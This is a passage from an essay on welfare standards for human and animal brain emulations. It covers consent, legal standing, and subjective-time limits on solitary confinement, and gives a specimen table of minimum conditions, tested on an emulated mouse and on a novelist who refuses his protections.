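An animal code requires keepers to act on an animal's behalf because the animal cannot agree or object. This is not enough for an adult human, who can do both. Webster is uneasy about this approach even for animals, because people decide whether a cow's life is worth living. He imagines a teenager, or a family under colonial rule, asking what right anyone has to tell them how they feel, and the librarian could ask the same question on her first morning.

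An emulation cannot consent to her own creation, because she does not yet exist. Chomanski compares emulations with airline passengers, who also depend on other people for their survival but chose to board. The nearest equivalent to that choice is the consent of the woman whose brain the engineers scanned. Her consent carries over if the emulation is the same person, but if scanning creates someone new, one woman has consented to risks that another will bear. Either way, the emulation's makers should ask for her consent soon after she wakes.

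Asking a human emulation about an experiment achieves little unless she can refuse it. Her refusal should stop the experiment even if every ethics committee has approved it. By contrast, a committee's approval is enough to begin animal research, whatever the animal does.

The librarian would also need legal standing, so that she could bring a case in her own name without waiting for an inspector to act. Animals depend on others to enforce the law for them, and Chomanski reports that this often goes badly in the United States. The federal Animal Welfare Act excludes most laboratory rats and mice, and some scholars say that the authorities enforce it poorly even for the animals it covers. He also finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people they are meant to.

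Copies would complicate this. Sandberg asked in the Live Science interview whether a contract binds both copies of a person who signed it, and how to stop someone from winning an election by copying himself. Legislators could take years to settle such questions, and they should not make emulations wait that long for the right to complain of ill-treatment. Each running copy should have that right separately, because each feels its own pain.

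### Fifteen days by which clock

The Nelson Mandela Rules, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2015, already limit solitary confinement for human prisoners to 15 consecutive days (United Nations, 2016). As APT's *Key Elements* sets out, the rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. They also prohibit dark or constantly lit cells. According to the United Nations' *UN Standard Minimum Rules on the Treatment of Prisons* (2015), even shorter periods of solitary confinement are only for exceptional cases and require an independent review.

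At k = 1,000, an emulation experiences 15 days in 21.6 minutes of clock time, so an operator could break the 15-day limit on isolation by leaving it alone during lunch. If the law counted clock time instead, the operator could leave it alone for 15 clock days, which it would experience as about 41 years.

The 22-hour part of the definition also needs to be measured in subjective time. An emulation that has company for three hours of every clock day is alone for only 21, so by the clock it is not in solitary confinement. But at k = 1,000, it experiences those 21 hours as nearly two and a half years alone.

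Welfare standards for slow emulations cannot measure time only subjectively. At k = 0.001, 15 clock days without visitors would seem to last 21.6 minutes, which is too short to require protection from isolation, but the emulation could still miss an important deadline. Limits on what an emulation has to endure should therefore use subjective time, and someone outside should track calendar deadlines on its behalf.

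Juan Méndez, then the UN's expert on torture, proposed the 15-day limit on solitary confinement in 2011 because research suggested that some of the harm could become irreversible around that point, but he admitted that any exact line would be arbitrary. It is also a limit on punishment, and a decent life needs much more company than a prison must provide to comply with it.

### A specimen standard for a newly started human emulation

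The draft below covers an emulated adult's first weeks. E marks a minimum supported by research on people or animals, and J marks one that rests on judgement. The triggers for pausing and the choice of who is responsible are all judgements. Times are given in subjective time. The advocate is someone the original person chose before the scan, and the operator cannot dismiss them.

| Condition | Minimum | Measure | Pause if | Responsible person |
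|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | A way to answer yes or no from the first minute (J) | Simple questions on waking | It is awake but gives no answer for ten minutes | Advocate |
| Internal signals | Carbon dioxide, appetite and blood-pressure signals in a healthy range (E) | Automatic check every second | It feels suffocated, or a signal is out of range for ten seconds | Body engineer |
| Body and senses | Touch, position and balance as well as sight and sound, with no added delay (E) | Movement tests, and questions about nausea and detachment | It has severe nausea, or cannot move for an hour | Body engineer |
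| Pain | A virtual painkiller that it controls (J) | Its own ratings, with a monitor as a second check | Severe pain lasts five minutes | Doctor |
| World | Varied sights and sounds, things to do, and control of its own lights and doors (E) | What it uses and what it asks for | Frightening hallucinations continue after a change of scene | World engineer |
| Company | Someone to talk to on waking and every day (E) | Record of conversations | It spends 24 hours alone without having asked to | Advocate |
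| Stable running | Activity in the range of healthy brains, and connections that can change (E) | Automatic check | It has a seizure or becomes suddenly confused | Run supervisor |
| Speed | k = 1, and an accurate outside clock (J) | Log that an outside body holds | The speed changes without its agreement | Run supervisor |
| Rollback, copying and editing | None unless the running emulation agrees (J) | The same log | The log shows a change it did not agree to | Advocate |
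| Access by strangers | Encryption, and a visitor list that it controls (J) | Record of every connection | An unknown connection appears | Security officer |
| Computing resources | A year's running costs in a separate fund (J) | Audit every three months | The host is about to close | Trustee of the fund |

An E does not mean that anyone has tested the minimum on an emulation, and the strength of the evidence varies between minimums. Everything known about breathing suggests that a false carbon dioxide signal would be terrible. The evidence for daily company comes largely from prisoners and volunteers who differed from the librarian in many ways, and no study shows that 24 hours is the right limit.

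Under the row on the body, if a generic spinal cord left an emulation nearly paralysed, its makers would have to pause it after an hour and improve the cord, or ask whether it was willing to continue. Some teams would not yet be able to start a human emulation at all, which seems right if the alternative is to paralyse someone without asking.

Suppose the librarian wakes and immediately feels that she is suffocating. The software pauses her ten seconds later, and an engineer finds the error. He could restore her to the moment before she woke, and she would never know. The draft forbids this because she has not agreed to it, so he has to correct the signal and let her continue with the memory. That seems harsh when she would lose only ten seconds. Before the scan, the original could agree to rollbacks of up to a minute in the first hour, provided that the log still showed what had happened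 and the advocate told the emulation about it.

An operator who finds the librarian's complaints expensive to fix could leave her paused. So besides setting a restart date, the operator should need the advocate's approval for any pause longer than a day by the outside clock. If an intruder triggered the pause, security staff would also need to look for stolen copies, since pausing the librarian would not help those copies.

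Inspectors should check the logs and talk to the emulation, without relying on the operator's manual. They should also publish their disagreements, as Hampton and colleagues recommend for animal panels.

### Testing the draft on an emulated mouse

An emulated mouse will probably come before an emulated librarian, and about half of the draft would apply to it. The mouse needs correct internal signals, a working body and stable running as much as the librarian does. Mellor and colleagues advise assessors to adapt their examples to each species, and the changes for a mouse would be large. Mice find their way mainly by smell and touch, so a world with only sight and sound, which the librarian might tolerate for a while, would leave a mouse almost lost. It should have other mice for company, although unfamiliar males often fight.

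An emulated mouse cannot answer questions, so researchers have to judge its welfare from its behaviour. They can offer it nesting material, a wheel and a lever that delivers a virtual painkiller, and see which it uses. In a living mouse, they can also score pain from narrowed eyes and bulging cheeks, but this would work with an emulation only if it had simulated facial muscles.

The rows that require agreement cannot be applied to an emulated mouse, because it cannot consent. Requiring its consent before restoring it to an earlier state would forbid every reset, including some that would spare it distress. An ethics committee could decide for the mouse, as committees do now for laboratory animals, and count every run against a limit on total suffering. Someone outside the laboratory should be able to challenge the decision in court.

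Copying existing law would not be enough. A rule modelled on the American Act might exclude mice. Bostrom describes the British licences as covering living vertebrates, and a court might hold that an emulation is not living.

Early mouse emulations may be so incomplete that people doubt whether they feel anything. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas. One thinks he hears knocking inside but admits he is not certain, and the other treats this uncertainty as a reason to go ahead. Doubt is a poor reason to leave out simulated nesting material, which takes almost no resources to provide, but a better reason to hesitate over a precaution that would stop a valuable experiment.

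### Testing it on an emulation that rejects its protections

Suppose an emulated novelist wants to run alone at k = 100 until he finishes a book. He finds the monitor intrusive, dislikes his advocate and says that a little misery helps him write. Interpreted strictly, the draft would require him to stay at k = 1 and have someone to talk to every day.

It would be wrong to impose the minimums for company, speed, comfort and monitoring on an emulation who knows what he is choosing. They exist for his benefit, so he should be able to give them up. The Mandela Rules protect prisoners, but they do not forbid anyone to live as a hermit. Webster would not let an animal or a child eat itself to death in the name of free choice, but few people think officials should supervise an adult's meals.

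His makers need to know that the refusal is his own. An operator could have threatened him, edited him, or repeatedly restarted him from the same checkpoint and asked again until he agreed. The advocate, or a replacement he likes better, should talk to him alone and check the log. In his first weeks, it would also be reasonable to try a subjective week of solitude before a year, because he may not yet know how he copes with being alone.

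He should not be able to give up the means of changing his mind. The button that pauses him and lets him call for help does not affect him if he never presses it. Without it, someone who agreed to a year alone and regretted it on the third day would have no way out. The outside log should also stay, since without it nobody could tell later what he had agreed to. His permission to run alone should expire after a fixed period of subjective time, and the advocate should then ask him again.

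He cannot give up protections that belong to other people. If he wants a companion at k = 100, the companion has to agree separately and keep its own button. If he copies himself to get more work done, each copy can refuse to write the book.
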